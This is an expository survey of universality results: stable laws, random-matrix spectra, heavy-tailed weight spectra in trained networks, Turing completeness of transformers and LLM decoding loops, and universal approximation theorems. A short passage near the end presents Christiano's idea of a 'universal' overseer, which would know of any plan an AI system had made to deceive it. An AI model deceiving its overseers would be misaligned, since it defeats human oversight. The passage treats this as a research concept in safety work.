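The theorem can also fail for independent numbers. Suppose the probability of a value larger than $x$ falls as $x^{-\mu}$. The variance is finite if $\mu>2$ and infinite if $\mu<2$. The largest of $n$ such numbers is of order $n^{1/\mu}$. If $\mu<2$, this grows faster than $\sqrt n$, and a few terms dominate the sum however many are added. For the Cauchy distribution, which has $\mu=1$, the average of a million numbers has exactly the same distribution as a single one.

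A limit still exists if the rescaling changes. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, varied the scale factor in the RG step and found that its fixed points are the strictly stable Lévy laws, which include the Cauchy distribution. For tails of power $\mu$ below 2, the sum of two copies must be divided by $2^{1/\mu}$. The law the sum approaches depends only on the power of the tail and the balance between the positive and negative tails. Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, applies nearly the same procedure to the largest of $n$ independent numbers, whose distribution can converge to one of three types, named after Gumbel, Weibull and Fréchet.

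### Eigenvalues

An eigenvalue of a square matrix $H$ is a number $\lambda$ for which $Hv=\lambda v$ has a solution $v$ other than zero. A Wigner matrix is a symmetric $N\times N$ matrix whose entries are random and independent, apart from the condition $H_{ij}=H_{ji}$, with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. As $N$ grows, the histogram of its $N$ eigenvalues approaches a semicircle,

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{4-x^2}\quad\text{for } -2\le x\le 2,$$

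whatever the distribution of the entries.

The average of $\lambda^4$ shows why. It equals $1/N$ times the sum of all products $H_{ij}H_{jk}H_{kl}H_{li}$. A product averages to zero unless each entry in it occurs an even number of times. Nearly all the remaining products contain two different entries, each squared, so their averages depend only on the variance. Together they contribute 2, which is the fourth moment of the semicircle. The products that contain one entry to the fourth power contribute only $m_4/N$, where $m_4$ is the fourth moment of the entries before their division by $\sqrt N$. Since $m_4$ is 1 for entries of $\pm1$ and 3 for Gaussian entries, the average of $\lambda^4$ differs by 0.002 between the two kinds of matrix when $N=1000$.

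The gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues follow a law of their own. Measured in units of the average gap, the gaps $s$ between independent random points on a line have density $e^{-s}$. For the eigenvalues of a Wigner matrix, the density is close to a formula that Eugene Wigner guessed while studying the energy levels of heavy nuclei,

$$p(s)=\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

Gaps smaller than a tenth of the average make up 9.5% of the gaps between neighboring independent points and 0.8% of those between neighboring eigenvalues, which seem to repel each other. The repulsion is stronger if the matrix entries are complex numbers and $H_{ji}$ is the complex conjugate of $H_{ij}$. Symmetry helps determine the universality class, as it does for magnets.

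The largest eigenvalue lies near 2 and fluctuates by an amount of order $N^{-2/3}$. The rescaled fluctuations follow the Tracy-Widom law, which again has a separate version for each symmetry. This law differs from the three limit laws for the maximum of independent random numbers because the eigenvalues are strongly correlated.

Mathematicians derived the local laws for Gaussian entries from exact formulas. The universality conjecture was that other entries give the same laws. In 1999 Alexander Soshnikov proved this at the edge of the spectrum for entries with symmetric distributions and rapidly falling tails. Proofs for the interior came about a decade later, using a method that László Erdős, Benjamin Schlein, Horng-Tzer Yau and Jun Yin developed in *The local relaxation flow approach to universality of the local statistics* (2009). They let the entries take a small random walk, which adds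 a little Gaussian noise to the matrix. The repulsion between eigenvalues brings neighbouring ones into their equilibrium arrangement after a time of about $1/N$, long before the whole histogram settles.

It remains to show that the noise made no difference. One way is to use a theorem that Terence Tao and Van Vu proved in *Random matrices* (2009), which states that two Wigner matrices have the same local statistics if the first four moments of their entries agree. The proof replaces the entries of the first matrix with those of the second, one at a time. If four moments match, each replacement has an effect of roughly $N^{-5/2}$, so the effects of about $N^2$ replacements add up to only $N^{-1/2}$. Most distributions have the same first four moments as some other distribution that contains a little Gaussian noise, so this theorem and the result for matrices with added noise together cover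 them.

These theorems required independent entries with mean zero and tails that decay roughly exponentially. Later work weakened the condition on the tails. The table gives the approximate thresholds for independent entries with power-law tails with exponent $\mu$.

| Quantity | Limit | Tails allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Gaussian | $\mu>2$ |
| Histogram of eigenvalues | semicircle | $\mu>2$ |
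| Gaps in the interior | same as for Gaussian entries | $\mu>2$ |
| Largest eigenvalue | Tracy-Widom | $\mu>4$ |

The largest eigenvalue is more sensitive because a single entry can determine it. The largest of roughly $N^2$ entries is of order $N^{2/\mu}$, or $N^{2/\mu-1/2}$ after division by $\sqrt N$. For $\mu<4$ this rescaled entry grows without limit as $N$ increases, and the largest eigenvalue moves outside the semicircle.

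The same pattern of gaps appears where no theorem applies. Quanta Magazine's *The Universal Pattern Popping Up in Math, Physics and Biology* includes uranium nuclei and the buses of Cuernavaca, Mexico, among its examples. A bus system is not a matrix with independent entries, so such a match is an observation that needs its own explanation.

### Wide random networks

An untrained neural network contains both sums and random matrices. Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons and a single output,

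$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the function that each neuron applies to its weighted total. All the weights are random and independent, and the $v_i$ have mean 0 and variance 1. The terms of the sum are then independent with a common distribution, so for large $N$ the output $f(x)$ is approximately Gaussian over the random choice of weights. The outputs for any finite list of inputs are also jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal derived this limit in the 1990s, and it extends to networks with more layers.

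With mean zero, a Gaussian process depends only on its kernel, the covariance of the outputs for two inputs:

$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E\big[\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\big].$$

If $\phi$ replaces negative totals with zero and the $w$ are standard Gaussian, then

$$K(x,x')=\frac{|x||x'|}{2\pi}\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. The correlation between the two outputs is 1 for inputs in the same direction, 0.32 for perpendicular inputs and 0 for opposite ones.

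The distribution of the $v_i$ affects the kernel only through its mean and variance. The weights $w$ enter through the sum $w\cdot x$, which is nearly Gaussian if many coordinates of the input contribute. If only one contributes, the shape of the distribution of $w$ can affect the kernel. For example, with $\phi=\tanh$ and an input whose only nonzero coordinate is 1, the average squared activation is 0.58 for weights of $\pm1$ and 0.39 for Gaussian weights of the same variance. This dependence disappears in the later layers of a wide network, where the sums run over many neurons.

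Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, follow the idea through training. They look for summary statistics, a small set of quantities that suffices to predict a network's performance as it learns. In a wide network these include a similarity matrix for each layer,

$$\Phi(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi(h_i(x))\,\phi(h_i(x')),$$

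where $h_i(x)$ is the total that reaches neuron $i$, together with a similar matrix for the gradients that drive learning. Depending on how the output and the learning rate scale with width, these matrices either stay fixed during training or change with the task. In both cases, the theory depends on the initial hidden weights only through their mean and variance.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues illustrate this with networks of three hidden layers, each 2,000 neurons wide, trained to sort ten examples into two randomly assigned classes. Some networks started with Gaussian weights and others with weights of $+1$ or $-1$. Their similarity matrices showed no substantial differences, although their weights still differed after training, because with a layer width $N$ this large, each weight changes by only about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.02 here. The demonstration is small, but it agrees with a calculation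 that does not depend on the task.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also point out that such a theory loses information about individual neurons by averaging over them. Suppose one neuron responds only to a first input and another only to a second, so that the activations are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(-0.71,0.71)$. Both neurons now respond to both inputs, but $\Phi$ has not changed. Two networks can therefore agree in every summary statistic even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other.

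### Heavy-tailed weight spectra

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney applied random-matrix theory to networks after training. Weight matrices are usually rectangular, so Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the eigenvalues of $W^TW$. If an $N\times M$ matrix has independent entries of variance $\sigma^2$, the Marchenko-Pastur law replaces the semicircle. After division by $N$, the eigenvalues fill the range between

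$$\lambda_\pm=\sigma^2\left(1\pm\sqrt{M/N}\right)^2,$$

for example from 0.25 to 2.25 if $\sigma=1$ and $N=4M$. Eigenvalues well outside this range indicate that training has put structure into the weights.

In a small image classifier, reducing only the batch size, the number of examples the network processes before each update, produced increasing structure in the eigenvalues. At a batch size of 250, the eigenvalues in one layer matched the Marchenko-Pastur law. At 32, several had separated from the rest, and at 2 the histogram had a heavy tail. Test accuracy generally improved as the batch size fell. Nearly all the large modern networks examined had heavy tails, which were fitted with a power law $\rho(\lambda)\sim\lambda^{-\alpha}$.

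Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, called this "Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality". They modelled trained weights as if they were random matrices with independent heavy-tailed entries, and distinguished three classes: $\mu$ below 2, between 2 and 4, and above 4. From the fitted exponents they built a quality score,

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l\log\lambda_l^{\max},$$

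where $L$ is the number of layers and $\lambda_l^{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue of layer $l$. Across more than 50 published image classifiers, the score correlated well with reported test accuracy within many series of related models, although computing it requires no data.

They explained that they meant universality in the sense of statistical physics, not that the score applies to every possible network. But their classes are much looser than those of physics. Xenon and carbon dioxide have the same $\beta$ to within about 0.01, whereas the exponents of trained layers nearly all lie between 2 and 5. According to their earlier paper, the fitting method is reliable only up to about 3.5. They also wrote that they could not say which mechanism, if any, was at work.

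Martin and Mahoney place large trained networks in their middle class, where $\mu$ is between 2 and 4, and state that the histogram there keeps its power-law tail even in the limit of infinite size. This conflicts with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which holds whenever the entries are independent and have finite variance. About $N^{2-\mu/2}$ entries are large enough to produce eigenvalues outside the Marchenko-Pastur range. For $\mu=3$ and $N=1000$, that is about 30 eigenvalues, or 3% of the total. These would look like a tail, but their share falls to zero as the matrix grows.

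Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) stress in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices are heavy-tailed but the entries are not, so independent heavy-tailed entries cannot be the cause. They add that other distributions, such as the log-normal, can be indistinguishable from a power law in practice. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) interprets Martin and Mahoney as offering another explanation, that the weights take on the heavy-tailed statistics of the data. Hodgkinson and colleagues object that different architectures trained on the same data would then have similar exponents, and they do not. Their own model derives heavy-tailed eigenvalues from structure in the matrix, without heavy-tailed entries. It leaves the exponent free to vary, so it explains why heavy tails recur but does not predict a shared exponent.

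*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) tested whether the exponent is related to performance. Martin and Mahoney's theory associates good training with values of $\alpha$ between 2 and 6. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks reached 96.8% accuracy, and the average exponent for every layer was inside this range. They then reset one layer at a time to its weights from before training. For the three middle layers, this often moved $\alpha$ far outside the range but lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Replacing a layer with fresh random weights gave a similar spread of exponents but reduced accuracy to chance. In another experiment, they kept the exponents between 2 and 6, 10 and 12, or 18 and 20 throughout training, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy.

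Another weakness of $\hat\alpha$ is that networks computing the same function can have different scores. In the simplest networks, multiplying one layer's weights by $b$ and dividing the next layer's by $b$ leaves every output unchanged but changes the sum in $\hat\alpha$ by $2(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\log b$. If the two exponents differ, a suitable choice of $b$ can therefore give the same function any score.

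These results show that the exponent is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. They do not refute the correlation that Martin and Mahoney reported, which concerned complete networks after ordinary training. Such training would not produce a network with one layer reset. Mason-Williams and colleagues accept that ordinary trained networks tend to have average exponents between 2 and 6, and attribute this partly to the usual choice of initial weights and partly to the training algorithm. If they are right, the networks have similar exponents because engineers initialize and train them in similar ways, and the similarity would disappear if those methods changed.

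Mahoney and other co-authors have since offered a statistical justification. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, concede that the earlier scores lacked one, and derive a new score from the final layer alone. With its free parameter at the best value, the score is, up to a constant,

$$\frac12\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}.$$

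Multiplying the layer by a constant does not change this ratio, so the rescaling objection no longer applies. The score tracked quality in several families of image and language models. The derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly. Large language models generally do not, so the support for using the score on them is only empirical. Because the score uses only the final layer, replacing an earlier layer with random numbers would ruin the network without changing the score.

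## A machine that can run any program

Turing universality is a claim about the range of programs one machine can run, unlike the results on critical exponents and eigenvalue gaps. Its standard definition uses Turing machines. Each has a tape of cells that hold symbols from a finite alphabet, a head over one of the cells, and a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, any mechanical procedure can be carried out by a Turing machine.

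Because the table of a machine $M$ is finite, one can write it as a string and put it on the tape of another machine. Given this string as its program, a universal machine $U$ returns whatever $M$ would return, or runs forever if $M$ does. The table of $U$ can be small. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has only 30 entries.

In the most direct design, $U$'s tape holds $M$'s table next to an encoded copy of $M$'s tape and state. $U$ finds the entry that applies, updates the copy and repeats. One step of $M$ may take $U$ many steps. The encoding has to be simple, because an encoder that could run $M$ by itself would make any machine look universal.

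### Rule 110

A universal system does not need to resemble a computer. Rule 110 acts on an infinite row of cells, each 0 or 1, which all change at once. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states the rule in two parts: a 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells keep their values. A single 1 among zeros develops as follows:

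```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
01110011
```

Matthew Cook had published a proof in 2004 that this rule is universal. Rule 110 has no head and no separate states, so the proof passes through simpler systems. The last of them is a cyclic tag system, which Cook invented for the purpose. It has a string of bits and a list of additions that it uses in rotation. Each step deletes the first bit of the string. If that bit was 1, the current addition goes on the end, and if it was 0, the system skips the addition. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) uses the list 101, 110, 10 and the string 11 as an example. The first four steps are

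$$11\to1101\to101110\to0111010\to111010.$$

The fourth step adds nothing because the string began with 0.

To get from a Turing machine to such a list, Cook first converts the machine into an ordinary tag system, which deletes a fixed number of symbols at each step and adds a string that depends on the first of them. He numbers the symbols and writes the $i$-th as a block of zeros with a single 1 in the $i$-th place. The cyclic tag system moves one place along its list for each bit it reads, so the 1 selects the $i$-th addition.

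Cook then had to build the cyclic tag system out of the patterns that Rule 110 produces. Small patterns called gliders travel at different speeds through the rule's repeating background. Cook encoded the string as groups of gliders in the middle of the row and the list as groups that repeat forever to the right. A third repeating pattern, on the left, turns newly added symbols into a readable part of the string. The gliders must be spaced so that every collision deletes a symbol and copies or discards an addition without leaving debris. For example, the length of each addition normally has to be a multiple of six. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the construction covers only a restricted class of cyclic tag systems, but this is enough because the class contains a universal one. With Cook's encoding, the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row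 if and only if the original Turing machine halts.

Rule 110's simulation of a Turing machine was at first exponentially slow because the conversion into a tag system represented the tape as a count, which can take about a million marks for a 20-digit binary number. In 2006 Neary and Woods found a conversion that needs only polynomial time. Rule 110 still requires a starting row filled with patterns that repeat forever on both sides. Computer scientists call this weak universality, to distinguish it from the universality of a machine whose tape starts blank except for a finite input.

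### What no program can decide

A universal machine needs unlimited tape, because for any fixed amount, some programs will need more. Physical computers have a fixed amount of memory. A computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ configurations, and if it returns to an earlier one, it will repeat itself forever. One could therefore decide whether any program on it halts by running the program for $2^n$ steps. Even with only 300 bits, that is about $2\times10^{90}$ steps, which is too many to run in practice.

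No procedure can decide, for every program with unlimited memory, whether it halts. Suppose a program $H$ could decide this for every program and input. Then one could write a program $D$ that takes the text of a program $p$ and uses $H$ to check whether $p$ halts when given its own text as input. If $p$ halts, $D$ loops forever, and if $p$ does not halt, $D$ halts. When $D$ is given its own text, it halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist. Cook's construction extends the result to Rule 110, so no procedure can decide, for every starting row of the kind he used, whether 01101001101000 will ever appear.

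Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in the early 1950s to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as answering "yes" to at least one input. We can assume that a program that never halts on any input lacks the property, since otherwise the same argument works for the opposite property. Let $g$ be a program that has the property. For any program $p$ and input $x$, one can write a program $q$ that first runs $p$ on $x$, discards the result, and then runs $g$ on whatever input $q$ received. If $p$ halts on $x$, then $q$ computes the same thing as $g$ and has the property. If $p$ does not halt on $x$, then $q$ never halts on any input, so it lacks the property. A procedure that decided the property for all programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

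Rice's theorem applies to what programs compute, not to their text, which one can inspect directly. It also rules out only a single procedure that works for every program, and programmers do prove particular programs correct. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always halts, and it has only finitely many possible inputs of words or pixels at a given length. One can therefore decide any question about its behaviour on those inputs by trying them all, although there may be too many to try in practice.

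### Where a transformer keeps its memory

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its attention layers, each position receives a weighted average of information from other positions. After a fixed number of layers, the transformer outputs one more token. A single pass always ends, so a transformer can be universal only if it runs repeatedly, adding each new token to the sequence, and has unlimited memory. Proofs that transformers are universal differ mainly in where they put this memory.

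One possibility is to use numbers with unlimited digits, as Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag did in the 1990s for recurrent networks, which update the same neurons at every step. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) explains that the method stores a string of bits as one fraction in base 4, with the digit 3 for a 1 and the digit 1 for a 0. The string 10 becomes $3/4+1/16=0.8125$, and 01 becomes 0.4375. To read the first bit, a neuron multiplies the fraction by 4, subtracts 2 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives 1 for the first string and 0 for the second. Each bit takes two binary digits, so a string of a million bits requires a number with two million binary digits.

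Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers are Turing complete, meaning that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. The proof allows a different transformer for each machine, but one of the machines is universal, so the transformer that simulates it can simulate all the others. The transformer produces one output for each step of the machine, containing the machine's state and the symbol under its head, and keeps no copy of the tape. One layer applies the machine's table to each step so far, and a second uses the resulting moves to calculate the head's position at each step. A third finds the last time the head was at the current cell and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote there. For a machine with 15 states and two symbols, the construction uses vectors of 49 numbers.

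This proof needs unlimited precision because longer computations have more positions to distinguish. Without position information, the output of these transformers depends only on the proportions of symbols in the input. They give the same output for $ab$ and $aabb$, so they cannot determine whether the number of $a$'s is even. Pérez and colleagues point out that fixed precision allows only a finite number of position codes, which amounts to a larger alphabet with the same weakness. Their proof also assumes hard attention, which puts weight only on the best-matching positions, while practical transformers use softmax attention, which spreads some weight over all positions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax attention, using position codes that depend on the distance between tokens.

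A transformer's numerical precision can stay fixed if its context window, the stretch of recent tokens it can read, grows instead. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) use the window as memory and treat it as a queue. At each step the oldest token drops out and a new one joins the end, so the contents of the tape circulate through the window. The window has to be about as long as the number of tape cells in use, $s$, and a computation of $t$ steps takes on the order of $ts$ tokens. For 1,000 cells and a million steps, that is roughly a billion tokens. The weights stay the same for longer inputs, but the position codes have to change with the length of the window.

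Whether a model that grows with its input is still one machine is a matter of definition. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many proofs are about a family of models whose window or precision grows with the input, while Turing completeness in the usual sense requires one fixed system. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calculates how much precision earlier proofs implicitly use. One proof, in which the transformer imitates a recurrent network, needs a number of bits proportional to the length of the tape.

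*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out intermediate steps. In very long inputs, rounding makes the position codes repeat and reduces small attention weights to zero. This does not contradict Li and Wang's result, because they allow the position codes to change. The paper also shows that the same kind of transformer becomes Turing complete as part of an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly and stores the results in an external memory of unlimited size.

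### Trained models

These proofs choose the weights by hand, so they show what the architecture can compute with the right weights, which training may never find. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, started instead from a trained model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They translated the 15-state universal machine into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Each rule applies when the string begins with a certain pair of symbols, and it adds one or two symbols to the end and deletes the first. In each cycle, the model receives a prompt containing all the rules, along with the first two symbols of the string. Its response is added to the end of the string, and the next cycle starts one symbol further along.

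Schuurmans and colleagues tested the model on all 2,027 pairs, and it responded correctly each time. They had switched off random sampling, so these responses cover every case that can arise and the loop simulates the universal machine on any input, though very slowly. With a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated head one cell to the left takes 200 calls to the model, and moving it one cell to the right takes about 980,000.

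The language model is only a small part of what makes this system universal. It looks up 2,027 entries without a mistake. The string provides the unlimited memory, and the model does not see most of it at any one time. The loop also reads from the front of the string, whereas normal decoding continues from the most recent tokens. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that the same loop can simulate any Turing machine with a 4-gram model, which is a table that predicts each symbol from the previous three.

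Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt with which Llama 4, whose weights are public, executes them all. They then took networks with random weights and trained only a codebook, which translates the symbols of the rules into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. For networks above a certain size, they found codebooks that let the network execute every rule. They conclude that training makes a language model easier to program but does not give it its computational power. However, they fitted the codebook to all 1,857 rules, so some of the programming happens in the encoding. The network must still do some of the computation, because the rules depend on pairs of symbols and the codebook handles symbols one at a time.

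Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that when a language model fails at a reasoning task, one can in principle blame the prompt. In the extended loop, a suitable prompt exists for every computable task. But people may be unable to find it, and it may have to spell out the whole algorithm, in which case the model only follows instructions. The argument doesn't cover a model that has to answer within its normal context window.

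*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small transformer to execute MicroPy, a simplified programming language that can express any computation. A surrounding procedure keeps the text within a bounded window. The training programs were random and meaningless, but the model then correctly ran programs that people had written for binary addition, multiplication and problems in logic. This is good evidence that training can produce a general interpreter, but not proof, because the tests covered only a sample of the unlimited set of possible programs.

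Qiao and colleagues compared three language models with agents built from them, on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. The agents performed one operation at a time and stored each result. At 30 operations, the agents' accuracy was higher by 18 to 35 percentage points. Expressions this short fit easily into a context window, so the theorem about unlimited length does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that errors accumulate when a model does the whole calculation in one response. The agent based on GLM4.5-air still got about one in six expressions wrong, although its design is Turing complete in theory.

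### Two other uses of the word

*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) tests whether a network trained on text can be reused for other kinds of data. The experiments froze the attention layers and most of the other weights of GPT-2, a language model, and trained only the input and output layers, the position codes and some scaling parameters. At numerical tasks, image classification and predicting how proteins fold, the resulting networks did about as well as networks trained entirely on those tasks. This suggests that layers trained on text can be useful for other data, but success on these tasks does not show that a system can run every program. An image classifier that gives one label after a fixed number of layers always halts, so it cannot be a universal machine. The paper cautiously says that the layers "may have properties amenable to efficient universal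 computation".

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, introduced another meaning in 2019 while considering schemes in which people with AI assistance supervise a more capable system. He called an overseer universal with respect to a computation if it is better informed than the computation, meaning that one would trust the overseer's answers over any beliefs one could reasonably attribute to the computation. For example, a universal overseer would know about any plan an AI system had worked out to deceive it.

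Turing's and Christiano's definitions both require one system to match every member of a large class, but Christiano's requires it to match their knowledge instead of their output. A person could work through a program with pencil and paper and get the same output without understanding the program's goal. Turing universality is therefore not enough for Christiano's purpose, because a machine that simulates a deceptive program only reproduces the deception.

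Defining what a computation "knows" is also difficult. One trivial program might output that P = NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, and another might output that P ≠ NP. One of them would be right, but neither answer would have any basis, and an overseer should not have to match a lucky guess. Christiano's definition therefore depends on which answers one would trust. He expected to refine it, and left open whether even a large team of people could satisfy it.

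## Networks that can approximate any continuous function

A neural network with a fixed number of layers cannot be a universal machine, but it can belong to a class that covers a very large set of targets. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer,

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The activation function $\phi$ can be any continuous function that tends to 0 for very negative totals and to 1 for very positive ones. The theorem is:

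*For every continuous function $f$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there are a number of neurons $N$ and weights $v_j, w_j, b_j$ such that $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ for every $x$.*

This is a coverage claim about a class of networks, because the network may depend on $f$ and on $\varepsilon$. The theorem sets no limit on $N$ or on the size of the weights. Digital filters made of delays and multipliers can approximate any continuous frequency response, and Cybenko wrote that one-layer networks "enjoy the same kind of universality".

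Cybenko argued by contradiction. If networks could not approximate some continuous function, one could assign positive and negative weight to parts of the cube of inputs, with the weight not zero everywhere, so that the weighted average of every possible neuron's output was zero. But multiplying a neuron's weights by a large number turns it almost into a step, with 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other. The total weight on each side of every flat boundary would then have to be zero, and Cybenko showed that this forces the weight to be zero everywhere. The proof shows that a suitable network exists but does not construct one.

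Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar theorem at about the same time, and Hornik showed in 1991 that $\phi$ need only be continuous, bounded and not constant. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and three co-authors proved that a continuous $\phi$ works exactly when it is not a polynomial. If $\phi(z)=z^2$, for example, every neuron computes a quadratic function of its input, and the sum of any number of quadratics is still a quadratic. On the interval from $-1$ to 1, every quadratic differs from $x^3$ by at least 1/4 somewhere. The function $\max(0,z)$, usually called ReLU, meets the condition because it is not a polynomial. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) lists related theorems, including one for convolutional networks.

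### Building $x^2$ from straight pieces

With ReLU neurons and a single input, one can build the approximation by hand. If $f$ is continuous, straight lines joining the points of its graph at equally spaced values of $x$ between 0 and 1 come as close to $f$ as one likes once the spacing is small enough. The neuron $\max(0,x-c)$ is zero up to $c$ and then rises with slope 1, so adding a multiple of it to the output changes the slope at $c$ and leaves the output to the left of $c$ unchanged.

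For $f(x)=x^2$ and $n$ pieces, the line from $i/n$ to $(i+1)/n$ has slope $(2i+1)/n$. The slope starts at $1/n$ and increases by $2/n$ at each point, so the network is

$$G(x)=\frac1n\max(0,x)+\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\max\!\left(0,x-\frac in\right).$$

Between two neighbouring points $a$ and $b$, the line lies above the curve $x^2$ by $(x-a)(b-x)$. This gap is largest halfway between them, where it equals $1/(4n^2)$ for $n$ equal pieces. The maximum error is 0.0625 with two pieces and 0.0025 with 10. This bound holds only on the interval $[0,1]$. To the right of it, the ten-piece network continues in a straight line with slope 1.9, so at $x=10$ its output is 18.1 instead of 100.

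The number of neurons needed can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of $d$ inputs into ten intervals gives $10^d$ cubes, which is 100 for two inputs and $10^{784}$ for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. A continuous function can take unrelated values at the centres of these cubes, and a network that reproduces them all needs roughly one adjustable number per cube. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

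Functions with more structure need far fewer neurons. The function $x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2$ is a sum of functions of one input, so ten neurons per input are enough to approximate each square with ten linear pieces. With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons approximate the function to within 0.25, while its values range from 0 to 100. In 1993 Andrew Barron described a large class of functions that $N$ neurons can approximate with a mean squared error of at most $C/N$ for any number of inputs, though the constant $C$ may grow with the number of inputs.

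### Transformers

Networks with narrow layers can also approximate any continuous function if they have enough layers. Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke proved that ReLU networks with $d$ inputs and one output need only $d+1$ neurons per layer. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019). With enough layers and trainable position codes, a transformer can approximate any continuous function that turns a sequence of $n$ tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers, into another such sequence. Two attention heads per attention layer are enough, along with four neurons in each feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately. The error is averaged over all inputs, so the transformer may still be far off in a small region.

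The construction works like a lookup table. Feed-forward layers first round every number to a grid. Attention layers then give each token a value that identifies the whole sequence, so that "I" in "I am happy" has a different value from "I" in "I am Bob". For example, if a sequence has two tokens with one number each and the grid spacing is 0.1, the attention layers raise the smaller number by ten times the difference between the two, then raise the other number by ten times the new difference. In the sequence (0.2, 0.5), the second token ends at 27.5, and in (0.3, 0.5) it ends at 18.5. Another layer uses the larger value to mark both tokens, and the remaining feed-forward layers convert each value into the required output.

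With a grid spacing of $\delta$, the number of layers is on the order of $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$. For four tokens of three numbers each ($n=4$, $d=3$) and $\delta=0.1$, this is about four trillion. Yun and colleagues argue that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case because the network has to memorise a separate output for every cell of the grid. They also point out that universal approximation, which concerns continuous functions, and Turing completeness, which concerns computation on discrete symbols, do not imply each other.

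### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but training may not find them. For example, the neuron $\max(0,x-2)$ outputs zero for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Changing its weights slightly doesn't affect these outputs, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training never changes them. If many neurons start this way, the others may be too few to approximate the target, even though the same network could do it with different weights.

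The theorem also does not tell us how many examples training needs. Suppose the training data for $x^2$ are the 11 points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The ten-piece network fits them exactly. One can then add three neurons that contribute

$$100\big[\max(0,x-0.42)-2\max(0,x-0.43)+\max(0,x-0.44)\big].$$

This is a spike of height 1 at $x=0.43$ that is zero at all 11 training points. The larger network fits the data just as well, but its error at 0.43 is about 1. Both functions are continuous, so the theorem applies to both, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce the smoother one.

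### One function, several sets of features

Even when two networks compute the same function, their features may differ. The neurons in the network for $x^2$ respond when $x$ is above some threshold. One can get exactly the same function between 0 and 1 from neurons that respond when $x$ is below a threshold:

$$G(x)=1-\left(2-\frac1n\right)\max(0,1-x)+\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\max\!\left(0,\frac in-x\right).$$

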